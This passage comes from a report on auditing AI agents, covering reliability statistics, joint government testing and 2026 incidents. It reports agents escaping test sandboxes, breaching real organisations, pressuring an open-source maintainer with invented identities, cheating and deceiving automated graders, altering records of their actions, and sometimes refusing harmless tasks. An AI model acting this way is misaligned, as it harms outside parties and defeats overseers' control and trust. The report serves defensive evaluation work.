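where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose the agent succeeds in nine runs out of ten. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and nine of them leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 20%. This looks wrong next to the 43% above, but a single set of ten runs is a small sample. If the true success rate is 90%, all ten runs succeed 35% of the time, which gives an estimate of 100%, and exactly one fails 39% of the time, which gives 20%. Over many repetitions of the test, the estimates average 43%. So the formula is right on average, but ten runs of one task are far too few for a pass^8 that anybody should rely on.

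A tester also can't calculate pass^k from an average success rate across different tasks. The two payments agents described earlier each handle 95 invoices in 100 correctly. One always fails on the five in foreign currency and always handles the other 95 correctly, so its pass^8 is 95%. The other fails on a random five each time, so its pass^8 is 0.95^8, or 66%. In general, the more the success rate varies between tasks, the further the true pass^k is above the figure calculated from the average.

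In Yao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded on about 61% of attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61^8) if all the tasks had been equally hard, and 61% if the agent had always succeeded on some tasks and never on the rest. The measured 25% means that the agent could do a fair number of tasks almost every time, but its success on many others varied from one attempt to the next.

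The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If the first run leaves a corrected supplier record behind, the next seven become easier. Casheekar and Tangirala point out that the formula's result is then no longer the probability that eight independent runs all succeed.

Rabanser and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on newer models. They tested 15 models dating from early 2024 to mid-2026, the latest of which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. For each task they calculated a consistency score of (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Consistency was modest for every model, and the newest models didn't reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones,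 perhaps because a larger model can solve a problem in more ways. Agents also tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, so one transcript is a poor guide to the sequence of actions in the next run.

These scores come from only five runs per task, which makes an erratic agent look better than it is. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but with five runs it averages 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one harness for each benchmark, and another harness might give different results.

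### The international joint testing exercise

In 2025 government institutes tested the same agents under different settings to learn which settings matter. The participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Commission. Their network published its results that July, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The institutes withheld the models' names and cared more about testing methods than scores.

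Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It ran two agents, A and B, on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and speakers of those languages in the other institutes marked the transcripts. A passed about 46% of the tasks and B about 23%. Some of the failures were refusals of harmless tasks or technical faults, so the agents didn't do harm in every task they failed.

Seah and colleagues had each model attempt each task once in each language. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so many of the differences between languages could be chance. They acknowledge the small sample and note that a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks. They also saw agents comply with one task and refuse a similar one for no apparent reason.

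The marking also varied. Two other models, C and D, judged the same transcripts, and their pass or fail verdicts differed from human verdicts in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. The judge models were usually too lenient. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and the judge models classed the request as harmless. People also disagreed among themselves, for example about whether it is safe to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

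Some of the original tests used a language model to generate the tools' replies, so the same call could get different answers. The institutes replaced the model with hand-written tools to make the replies consistent, but some of these tools didn't behave like the real products. For instance, a simulated GitHub search didn't accept a common way of searching for a user's files, and agents kept trying it. A few agents also noticed that they were in a simulation, which can affect how they act.

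UK AISI led the cybersecurity work. It, the European AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models, E and F, on 119 hacking exercises, 40 from a benchmark called Cybench and 79 from another called Intercode. Each model attempted each exercise ten times, and the institutes then changed one setting at a time:

| Setting | What the institutes tried | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.55 to 1.15 | Higher values hurt Model E but not Model F |
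| Token limit | 5 million instead of 2.5 million | Almost none |
| Instructions | Extra advice on reasoning | No significant effect |
| Tools | Removing Python or the command line | No significant effect |
| Number of attempts | Up to ten | Uncertainty fell until the fifth attempt, then levelled off |

The choice of benchmark mattered more than any of these settings. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the work, reports the temperature result the other way round, with Model F getting worse. The full account is more convincing because it gives the success rates and a likely explanation, which is that Model F's other settings ruled out the least likely tokens and so limited the effect of temperature. In the fraud tests, South Korea varied Model A's temperature from 0 to 1 and found no significant difference in safety.

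On Intercode, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 57% of the tasks, and Model E on 49%. For about half the tasks, a single attempt would therefore have given an arbitrary answer. Yet going from five attempts to ten hardly improved the estimate of the overall success rate, probably because more attempts can't make up for having few tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time on average, and its success rate varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With 79 tasks, the standard error is 3.8 points after five attempts at each and 3.6 after ten. Five attempts at each task make 395 in total, and using them on 395 different tasks instead would have reduced the standard error to 2.3 points. Auditors should therefore use many tasks to estimate an average, and many attempts at each task to measure consistency.

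The token limit caps how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. When the institutes doubled it, Model E solved hardly any more Cybench tasks, even though it ran into the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. Hitting the limit often can therefore be a misleading sign that an agent needs more room. The institutes also studied lower limits without running new tests. They counted a completed run as a success only if the agent had solved the task with fewer tokens than the limit in question, so one set of runs gave results for every limit up to 5 million tokens. This assumes that the agent doesn't work differently when it has less room.

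Based on the cybersecurity work, UK AISI recommends that testers try settings such as temperature on a few representative tasks and choose suitable values for each model. It also recommends setting the token limit beyond the point where extra tokens stop helping, and checking that every task is possible, since the agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. From the fraud tests, the institutes concluded that testers should examine the agent's whole trajectory and test the judge's instructions before relying on its verdicts.

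These recommendations suit an auditor who wants a fair measure of what an agent can do. They are less useful for estimating how a deployed agent behaves, because customers may not choose the best settings. The institutes also tested only two models in the cybersecurity work, and found no significant effect from changes that mattered in other experiments. For example, Wiedmann and colleagues found that what the instructions told the agent about the job had large effects.

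### How many clean runs rule out a failure?

Suppose the payments agent completes a long series of runs without ever paying a thief. If it fails with probability p in each run, independently of the others, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

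When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If an agent has no failures in n independent runs, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The 95% means that if the true rate were higher than 3/n, n runs without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. The rule sets the limit too high for very short series, where the exact formula is better. With the exact formula, five clean runs rule out only failure rates above 45%, and ten only those above 26%.

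The table gives the number of clean runs for several failure rates and the cost of those runs at 23 cents each, the price in the experiment with 432 configurations.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $690 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $6,900 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $690,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | $690 million |

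Even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a company that ran a million tasks could expect 100 failures. Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm, since 100 misspelled replies to suppliers would hardly matter but 100 payments to thieves might.

A good agent can also fail this test. If the standard is 1 failure in 10,000 runs and the agent's true rate is 1 in 100,000, it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 runs. The auditor can allow for one failure, but then needs about 47,000 runs to establish the same bound, and should fix that number before starting. An auditor who keeps adding runs until the result looks good can't claim 95% confidence.

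The 3/n bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If a judge model misses 20% of failures, the bound rises to 3/(0.8n), and the auditor needs 37,500 apparently clean runs to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000. The judge models' errors in the joint exercise were large enough to make this a serious concern.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the auditor reaches 30,000 runs by giving the agent 300 invoices 100 times each. If the agent always fails on some invoices and never on others, the 29,700 repeats add almost no information. Even if no run fails, the auditor can conclude only that the agent would fail on fewer than about 1 in 100 invoices of this kind. When failures are rare, testing new situations is usually more informative than repeating old ones.

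Even 30,000 different invoices support a conclusion only about invoices from the same source. If they all came from last year's records, the result doesn't cover a new kind of forgery. If the model or tools change, the old runs no longer count towards the bound unless the auditor has another reason to think the failure rate is unchanged.

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. According to Rabanser and colleagues, American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming that rate through testing alone would take three billion hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years on one machine. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that no practical amount of testing could establish such low failure rates.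 A common workaround is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and assume that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli rejected this too, because confirming that assumption at such low failure rates would also take too much testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking how well a clean record predicts future reliability. For an assessor who knows nothing else about the system, the chance that it will run without failure for as long again is only about one half. If the payments agent has completed 30,000 clean runs, it has about an even chance of failing at least once in the next 30,000. An assessor can be more confident with other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works. But confidence in an extremely low failure rate has to come mostly from that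 evidence, which is weaker for a language model than for software whose code an assessor can read.

Their argument is about extreme requirements. A company that can tolerate one mistake in 1,000 invoices can test for that error rate at modest cost, as long as the test invoices resemble the real ones.

### Ways to need fewer runs

The simplest way to reduce the number of runs is to test only the cases where a failure can happen. Suppose 1% of invoices carry an altered bank account, and the agent can pay a thief only on those. If the agent correctly handles 300 different invoices with altered accounts, the auditor can conclude that it fails on fewer than 1 in 100 of them, or fewer than 1 in 10,000 of all invoices. Reaching the same bound without targeting altered invoices would take 30,000 runs. But if thieves send enough forgeries to raise the share to 10%, the bound becomes 1 in 1,000. The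 bound also doesn't cover a thief who gets paid in some other way, for example by changing the supplier database.

Another approach is to extrapolate from near misses. A model that never did something harmful in a test may still have had a small probability of doing it, and that probability varies by input. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated this probability for each input in a test set and studied the highest values. The maximum rose predictably as they included more inputs, so they could forecast it for up to 1,000 times as many inputs as they had tested.

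They rely on a regularity that appears when probabilities are written as powers of ten, so that one in a million is 10^−6. Far enough into the extremes, taking ten times as many inputs multiplies the exponent of the highest probability by a roughly constant factor. If the highest probability that the payments agent pays a thief is 10^−6 among 100 invoices and 10^−4 among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a third. If this pattern continues, the highest probability is about 10^−2.7, or 1 in 460, among 10,000 invoices and about 10^−1.8, or 1 in 60, among 100,000. This would warn the company that some invoice in a year's business could well fool the agent, even though the agent paid no thieves in the test.

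The forecast fails if the pattern breaks. Past 10,000 invoices, there may be a kind of forgery that works for a different reason, and nothing in the first 1,000 would reveal it. The tested invoices also have to come from the same source as the real ones, so the forecast doesn't cover an attacker who adapts. Finally, the auditor has to measure very small probabilities. If the developer discloses the model's token probabilities, the auditor can use them to calculate the probability of a particular short reply. But an agent can reach a bad payment by many routes over 20 steps, so the auditor may have to run each invoice many times. With 1,000 runs of an invoice, a probability much below 1 in 1,000 will usually be measured as zero.

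An auditor can also use records of an earlier system and run new tests only where those records are sparse. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) presents a method for this called CAD. Suppose the old payments agent nearly always passed altered bank accounts to an employee, but its replacement emails the supplier to confirm them about half the time. The company's records then contain few cases that show what happens after such an email, a gap the paper calls a blind spot. The auditor fills it with *probes*, extra runs in which the auditor's own program chooses the actions. The auditor then combines the probes with the records, giving more weight to cases the new agent would meet more often, to calculate how well the new agent would perform on average.

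To choose the probes, CAD minimises a measure of mismatch:

Ψ = Σ d² / q,

where d is how often the new agent would take a given action in a given situation, q is how often the combined data contain it, and the sum runs over all situations and actions. A perfect match gives Ψ = 1, and an upper limit on the estimate's squared error is proportional to Ψ divided by the number of runs. In the example, the new agent splits its decisions evenly between asking an employee and emailing the supplier, so d is 0.5 for each. If the records contain 99% of one and 1% of the other, then Ψ = 0.25/0.99 + 0.25/0.01, or about 25. Adding an equal number of runs of the new agent itself reduces Ψ to 1.3. Adding the same number of probes that always email the supplier reduces it almost to 1.

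In practice, the auditor can't send the system straight to step 12, because every probe has to start at the beginning and get there through steps the system could actually take. CAD accounts for this. It also works in rounds, usually three, and uses each round's results to plan the next.

Li and colleagues first tried the method on a small grid of 15 squares, where an agent has to get round a wall. The agent's true average score was about 3. Estimates based on 100 records of a different agent, which rarely went past the wall, had a typical error of about 3 as well, so they were useless. Adding five runs of the agent itself reduced the error to 0.9, while adding five probes chosen by CAD instead reduced it to 0.3. With 200 of either, the error was below 0.1 and the choice hardly mattered. In a driving simulator that used real traffic records, 50 probes chosen by CAD gave about half the error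 of 50 runs of the driving agent. In one of the seven driving set-ups, running the agent was slightly more accurate.

None of these experiments involved a language-model agent, and the method would be hard to apply to one. It requires the auditor to know the probability of each action the agent might take, and to sort situations into a manageable number of groups. Speeds and distances summarize a driving situation fairly well, but a mailbox full of emails has no similarly simple summary. CAD also estimates average performance, which barely changes if the agent pays a thief once in 10,000 invoices. Li and colleagues leave estimating rare, very bad outcomes to future work.

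## Can an agent be tested realistically without doing real harm?

An auditor learns little from 30,000 clean runs if the test invoices and the test bank behave differently from the real ones. The most realistic test of the payments agent would use the company's own mailbox, suppliers and bank account, but a failure would send real money to a thief, and nobody could reset the bank for the next run. A sealed simulation is safe, and the auditor can restart it from the same point as often as necessary, but its results may not carry over to real use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, said it is very difficult to make sure that results mean much outside the specific settings tested.

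In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that agents had attacked real organisations during tests. In two of the three cases, the testers had thought the agents couldn't reach the internet.

### Four settings for the payments agent

| Setting | What the agent works with | Reset between runs | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock tools | Prepared replies | Easy | None |
| Replicas | Working copies of the mailbox, supplier database and bank | Possible if the tester restores every copy | None, unless a copy has a live connection |
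| Isolated network | The company's actual software, with no outside connection | Slow | None, unless the agent finds a way out |
| Supervised live trial | The real mailbox, suppliers and bank | Impossible | Real, but limited by supervision |

A *mock tool* is a stand-in for a real one. When the agent submits a payment, the mock bank returns "accepted" and no money moves. This is enough to check that the spending limit works. Mock tools are a poor way to study judgement, because a capable agent makes requests that the testers didn't prepare for, as happened with the simulated GitHub search in the international joint exercise. If the agent looks up who owns an account and the mock bank has no name to return, the tester can't learn what the agent would have done with it.

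Testers can learn more from a replica. A good copy of the bank keeps balances, rejects some payments and processes others overnight, but somebody has to build it and update it whenever the real bank changes its service. Testers can avoid some of that work by running the company's own accounting software and mail server on an isolated network, one with no outside connection. The agent then encounters the software's actual faults, although the testers still have to play the suppliers.

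In a supervised live trial, an employee approves each payment before it leaves. The auditor can limit the harm further by putting the number of an account it controls on the forged invoices, so that it can return any money the agent sends there. The agent could still send a confusing email to a genuine supplier or spoil a record that other staff rely on. Supervision is also slow. At five minutes per approval, 500 invoices take about 42 hours and 30,000 take 2,500 hours, which is more than a year's work for one person.

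An easier compromise is to let the agent read the live mailbox but redirect its payments and replies to mock tools, while an employee does the actual work. The invoices are then real, but no supplier receives the agent's emails, so the trial can't show what would have happened next.

### The July breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model not intended for release, could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents worked in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off. They had no direct internet access but could install software packages through an internal server. The agents found a flaw in that server and used it to reach the internet. They then looked for solutions to their tasks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and between 11 and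 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

The tasks themselves were part of the cause. Despite many attempts, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised on the package server. Agents that worked on a task for longer were also more likely to join the discussion. Setting an impossible task with a generous limit can give agents a reason to look for a way out, as it did here, even if the tester sees it as a harmless way to find the top of their ability.

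OpenAI also had warnings. In May agents had used the same server to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the test, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity brought the server down, and investigators found that somebody or something had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI closed the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents got out through another flaw the next day.

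OpenAI has since put two separate layers of network controls around high-risk tests and required the agents' code to run inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers isolated from the real one. It is also extending automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they receive a serious alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI claims this monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made the claim, and when an alarm went off in June, nobody stopped the test.

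After the breach, OpenAI repeated the test with the harness and instructions that its customers get. In preliminary experiments, this cut the rate at which the model attacked systems outside its task by a factor of more than 100. The result supports OpenAI's argument that its customers face a much lower risk. It also means that testing a model's capabilities with its safeguards off is a poor way to estimate how a deployed agent will behave, so an auditor may need to test both with and without safeguards.

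### Misconfigured tests of Claude

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In a later assessment, Anthropic counted four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave the agent access to the open internet.

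In the Hugging Face case the agents had to find a way out, whereas here there was nothing to escape from. The false description may also have mattered, because a model that believes it is in a simulation has reason to treat every target as fictional. The payments company could easily have a similar problem if a tester told the agent that the bank was simulated but left the real bank's login details in the configuration file. A simple precaution is to try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment before each series of runs, and to start only if the attempt fails.

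Anthropic also searched its old transcripts for other cases. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but recovering four known cases is a weak test of the search, because one that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time.

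### UK AISI's 122 runs

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge on two simulated computer networks, in 122 runs overall. To measure the most that the models could do, the institute let them download tools from the open internet and switched off the developers' *cyber classifiers*, the filters that block dangerous activity.

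In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The most serious was an attempted *supply-chain attack*, in which an attacker hides harmful code in software that other people will install. An agent proposed such code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

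Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). Neither percentage is a good estimate of a failure rate, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and the runs weren't independent: later agents used what an earlier one had left behind. The other five models took no such actions in the remaining 44 runs, but with about nine runs each, that rules out only failure rates above about 28% for each model.

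Several mistakes in the test's design contributed. In some runs the instructions were wrong, so the agent believed no permitted solution existed. UK AISI thinks this encouraged the behaviour but doesn't fully explain it, because agents also went out of bounds in runs with correct instructions. OpenAI points out in its account that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that UK AISI had run the agents without network restrictions. Because the classifiers were also off, he found the attacks on real targets entirely unsurprising.

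Detection was also late. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and a general security system not designed to watch the agents detected it on 28 July. UK AISI then stopped every run within an hour. It has since decided to justify internet access case by case, monitor runs as they happen, and check that each task can be solved by the intended route. It is also reviewing past tests for similar behaviour. An October update listed on UK AISI's blog describes further security changes and the remaining work.

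Restricting the agents to a few approved download sites would probably have prevented most of the harm. But OpenAI's agents had that kind of narrow access and got out through the package server. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who took part in an outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, argues in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that relying on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months. She would rather change what motivates them to cheat. An auditor who has to run a test next week can't wait for that, and using several independent barriers with somebody watching is still much better than relying on one.

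### Letting a harmful action happen in a simulation

In September UK AISI studied supply-chain attacks again, this time in a simulation. According to UK AISI's blog post, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the agents' task.

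In the simulation, UK AISI could run tests that would have been indefensible on the live internet. It could let attacks finish instead of stopping them at the first sign of trouble, and so count completed attacks as well as attempts. It could also put both models in the same situation repeatedly, whereas the outcome in July depended on whether a particular maintainer was paying attention.

The percentages apply only under the test's conditions. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, while a customer's agent would normally have those filters and a different task. The 29.2% result shows that the model will attack fairly often without being asked when nothing stops it, but it is not the chance that a deployed Astra agent will attack somebody.

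OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's figures from a different test, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also reports that in realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions such as unauthorised transactions. Both sets of results can be correct because they come from different situations. The office tests are relevant to a company choosing a model for its payments agent, but they don't show that Astra generally stays within its bounds.

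### Agents that cheat

An agent can also make a test result invalid without leaving the test environment, by finding a way to score well without doing the task. UK AISI calls this cheating, and every model it checked for cheating tried it. According to The Decoder, the rate of attempts in UK AISI's cybersecurity tests ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, although nobody had prompted the models to cheat. GPT-5.4's rate is based on 67 of 475 runs and has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the difference between it and GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6% may be due to chance. UK AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat.

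Cheating creates a problem for anyone who has to report a score. Suppose an agent reaches the right answer in 240 of 475 runs. It cheats in 67 runs, and in 50 of those the cheating works. The tester could report any of these:

- 240/475 = 51%, counting successful cheating as success
- 190/475 = 40%, counting every cheated run as a failure
- 190/408 = 47%, leaving out the 67 cheated runs

Counting cheated runs as successes overstates the agent's ability to do the task. Counting them as failures can understate it, because the agent could sometimes have found the answer honestly. Leaving them out skews the result if the agent cheats more on hard tasks, as it may well do. An auditor should publish the success rate calculated all three ways, along with the number of cheated runs, which may be the most important result for a safety audit.

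Detecting the cheating is difficult too. The models UK AISI tested didn't reliably admit it when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. The agents in the Hugging Face case were more open, and OpenAI found them reasoning explicitly about how to deceive the automated graders, for instance by altering outputs to hide how they had obtained an answer. It found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. They did try to change records of their actions, but the attempts OpenAI observed didn't affect the logs that graders and monitors use. According to Cotra, the agents kept studying the scoring system even after they had found the answers.

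OpenAI traces some of this behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received full marks, so the training process reinforced the trick. The rate of cheating rose during the training runs that produced the research model. But Mallen told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat to pursue a long-term goal beyond the task at hand. If he is right, the main risks of cheating are inaccurate tests and harm to users who can't check an agent's work.

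The best way to prevent the payments agent from falsifying the evidence is to grade it on records it cannot change. If the grader checks that the ledger balances and the agent can edit the ledger, the agent can pass by inventing an entry. The grader should use the bank's own record of payments, which the agent can read but not edit.

### Agents that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because an agent might behave well only when it thinks somebody is checking. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that when a model knows it is being watched, testers have to work out how it would behave in real use. In a statement quoted by NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam says he believes people are losing the ability to test models in situations where the models don't think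 they are being watched or controlled.

Details of the test environment can reveal to an agent that it is being tested. In April UK AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sealed environment on its research platform and took some precautions to keep the agent from learning where it was. According to the summary on UK AISI's blog, the agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A test of the payments agent would also contain clues. The supplier database might have only a dozen companies in it, or every email in the mailbox might have arrived in the same minute.

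To detect whether a model suspects a test, a tester can look for remarks in its written reasoning, such as a comment that a supplier looks invented. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used unprompted signs of this awareness in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which examined whether models would sabotage AI safety research. According to a summary on the website Nexairi Mentis, they found no confirmed sabotage by any of four models, and fewer unprompted signs of awareness in a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 than in the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. A fall in such remarks could mean that the model suspects a test less often, or that it still suspects one but doesn't write this down. OpenAI concluded from its tests of Astra that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

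A tester can also ask the model afterwards whether it thought the situation was real, although the question may suggest the answer. Neither method shows whether awareness changed what the agent did. To find that out, the auditor has to run the same test with and without the clues. Suppose the payments agent pays 5% of forged invoices when nothing suggests a test, and 2% when the mailbox address contains the word "test". Around 600 runs of each version would give the auditor about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the comparison covers only the clues the auditor thought of. If the agent recognises both versions as tests, it will behave the same way in both, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that awareness has no effect.

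Awareness could also make an agent behave worse. An agent that is sure the bank is fictional might pay a suspicious invoice to see what happens, and the auditor would overestimate the danger. The July incidents don't show which effect is more common. UK AISI calls its evidence so far mixed. It can't yet tell when its agents understood that they were acting on the real world, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario.

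### Better simulations and records of real use

One response to both problems is to make simulations more like the real world. Testers can fill the mailbox with years of ordinary correspondence and use the actual accounting software. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems, takes this approach in *FrontierCyber*, a cybersecurity test described in its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The company gives agents real software and hardware without planting any flaws. This removes one clue that the situation is artificial, and a success shows that the agent can find a flaw in a real product. But with no planted flaw, the testers may not know whether a task has a solution. Most of the medium and hard tasks remained unsolved, and the Hugging Face breach shows how agents may respond to tasks they can't solve. Realistic tasks like these need stronger containment than artificial ones.

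Longer and more realistic runs are also harder to inspect. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a single run in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning paper from a research brief. The agent gave parts of the work to 79 sub-agents, and together they generated almost 13 million tokens. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 16 working weeks to read that much text. The Transect tool uses language models to label the phases of a run and links each label to the place in the transcript where the behaviour occurred, so a reviewer can read the doubtful passages instead of everything. Pilditch and colleagues warn that a label isn't necessarily correct because the models agree on it. For example, they may all miss the one email in which the payments agent misled a supplier.

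Testers can also build situations from records of real use. OpenAI assessed Astra partly with a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. Real tasks include half-finished work and vague requests, which invented tasks rarely do, and a model has less reason to suspect a test. A sample this large can also reveal fairly rare problems. If a failure never occurred in 54,000 independent tasks, the rule of three would put its rate below 1 in 18,000 for tasks of the same kind.

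A record can't guide the test once the new agent does something different. If the agent emails Harlow Print to confirm an account and last year's employee didn't, the tester or a language model has to invent the reply, and from then on the run is an ordinary simulation. Records also come from particular users, and OpenAI's engineers probably don't use Codex the way its customers do. An outside auditor would also need permission to read the company's email.

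### Monitoring after release

Some behaviour appears only after people start to use an agent for real work. The Institute for Security and Technology draws this lesson in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, based on Anthropic's documents about the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour safety review before its staff began to use it widely as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared later, in monitored internal use. Long tasks on connected systems had been hard to examine in a day. The institute therefore argues that developers should still test such systems before release, but should also release them in stages, monitor them continuously and renew their authorisation regularly.

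For the payments agent, this could mean starting with 50 invoices a week from long-standing suppliers and adding others only after a month without serious mistakes. An employee would also check a random sample of completed payments against the bank's records, because the monitor's own record doesn't include the failures it missed. Monitoring also covers conditions that the auditor didn't think to test, including new kinds of forgery and changes to the model.

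Precautions also have to begin before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued after the Hugging Face breach that a capable model with the wrong aims could already do harm during training or internal tests, according to the Axios article on testers. All three of the summer's disclosures fit his argument, since none of the agents involved was serving a customer at the time.

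False alarms limit how well monitoring works in practice. Suppose the company handles 1,000 invoices a month and the agent tries to pay a thief once in every 10,000. The monitor holds 90% of fraudulent payments, but also 1% of legitimate ones. Over ten months, staff will review about 100 false alarms and one real fraud. By then they may be approving held payments without much thought. OpenAI's experience in June shows that even security specialists can investigate a genuine warning and let the test continue.

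Timing is the other limit, because UK AISI's alert came up to three days after the first unsanctioned action and a thief can empty an account much faster. A company can gain some time by delaying the first payment to any changed bank account for two days. This gives an employee a chance to phone the supplier, though honest suppliers wait a little longer for their money.

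## What are external auditors allowed to see and run?

One external auditor of the payments agent might get only a customer's login, which would let them send the agent invoices and see which ones it paid, but not read the monitor's instructions or the results of the developer's own tests. Another might work at the developer's office, with a copy of the software and permission to question staff. If both report that the agent paid no thieves, the second auditor's report is stronger evidence, because that auditor could look for more kinds of fault.

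### Access to the model

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main forms of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Sets of test questions and attacks written by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
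| White-box | The weights, the activity inside the network and the ability to retrain it | Stronger automated attacks, study of the model's inner workings, further training |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data and internal test results | Checks on the developer's methods, and tests aimed at known weaknesses |

An auditor with the weights can calculate how a small change to any part of an invoice would alter the model's response, and use this to search automatically for an invoice that fools it. The auditor can also train the model a little further, which can reveal harmful abilities that it doesn't normally show. Without token probabilities, an auditor can't easily forecast rare behaviour from cases where the model almost produced it. An auditor who has the weights but no documents still can't tell how the developer trained the model or what the developer found in its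 own tests.

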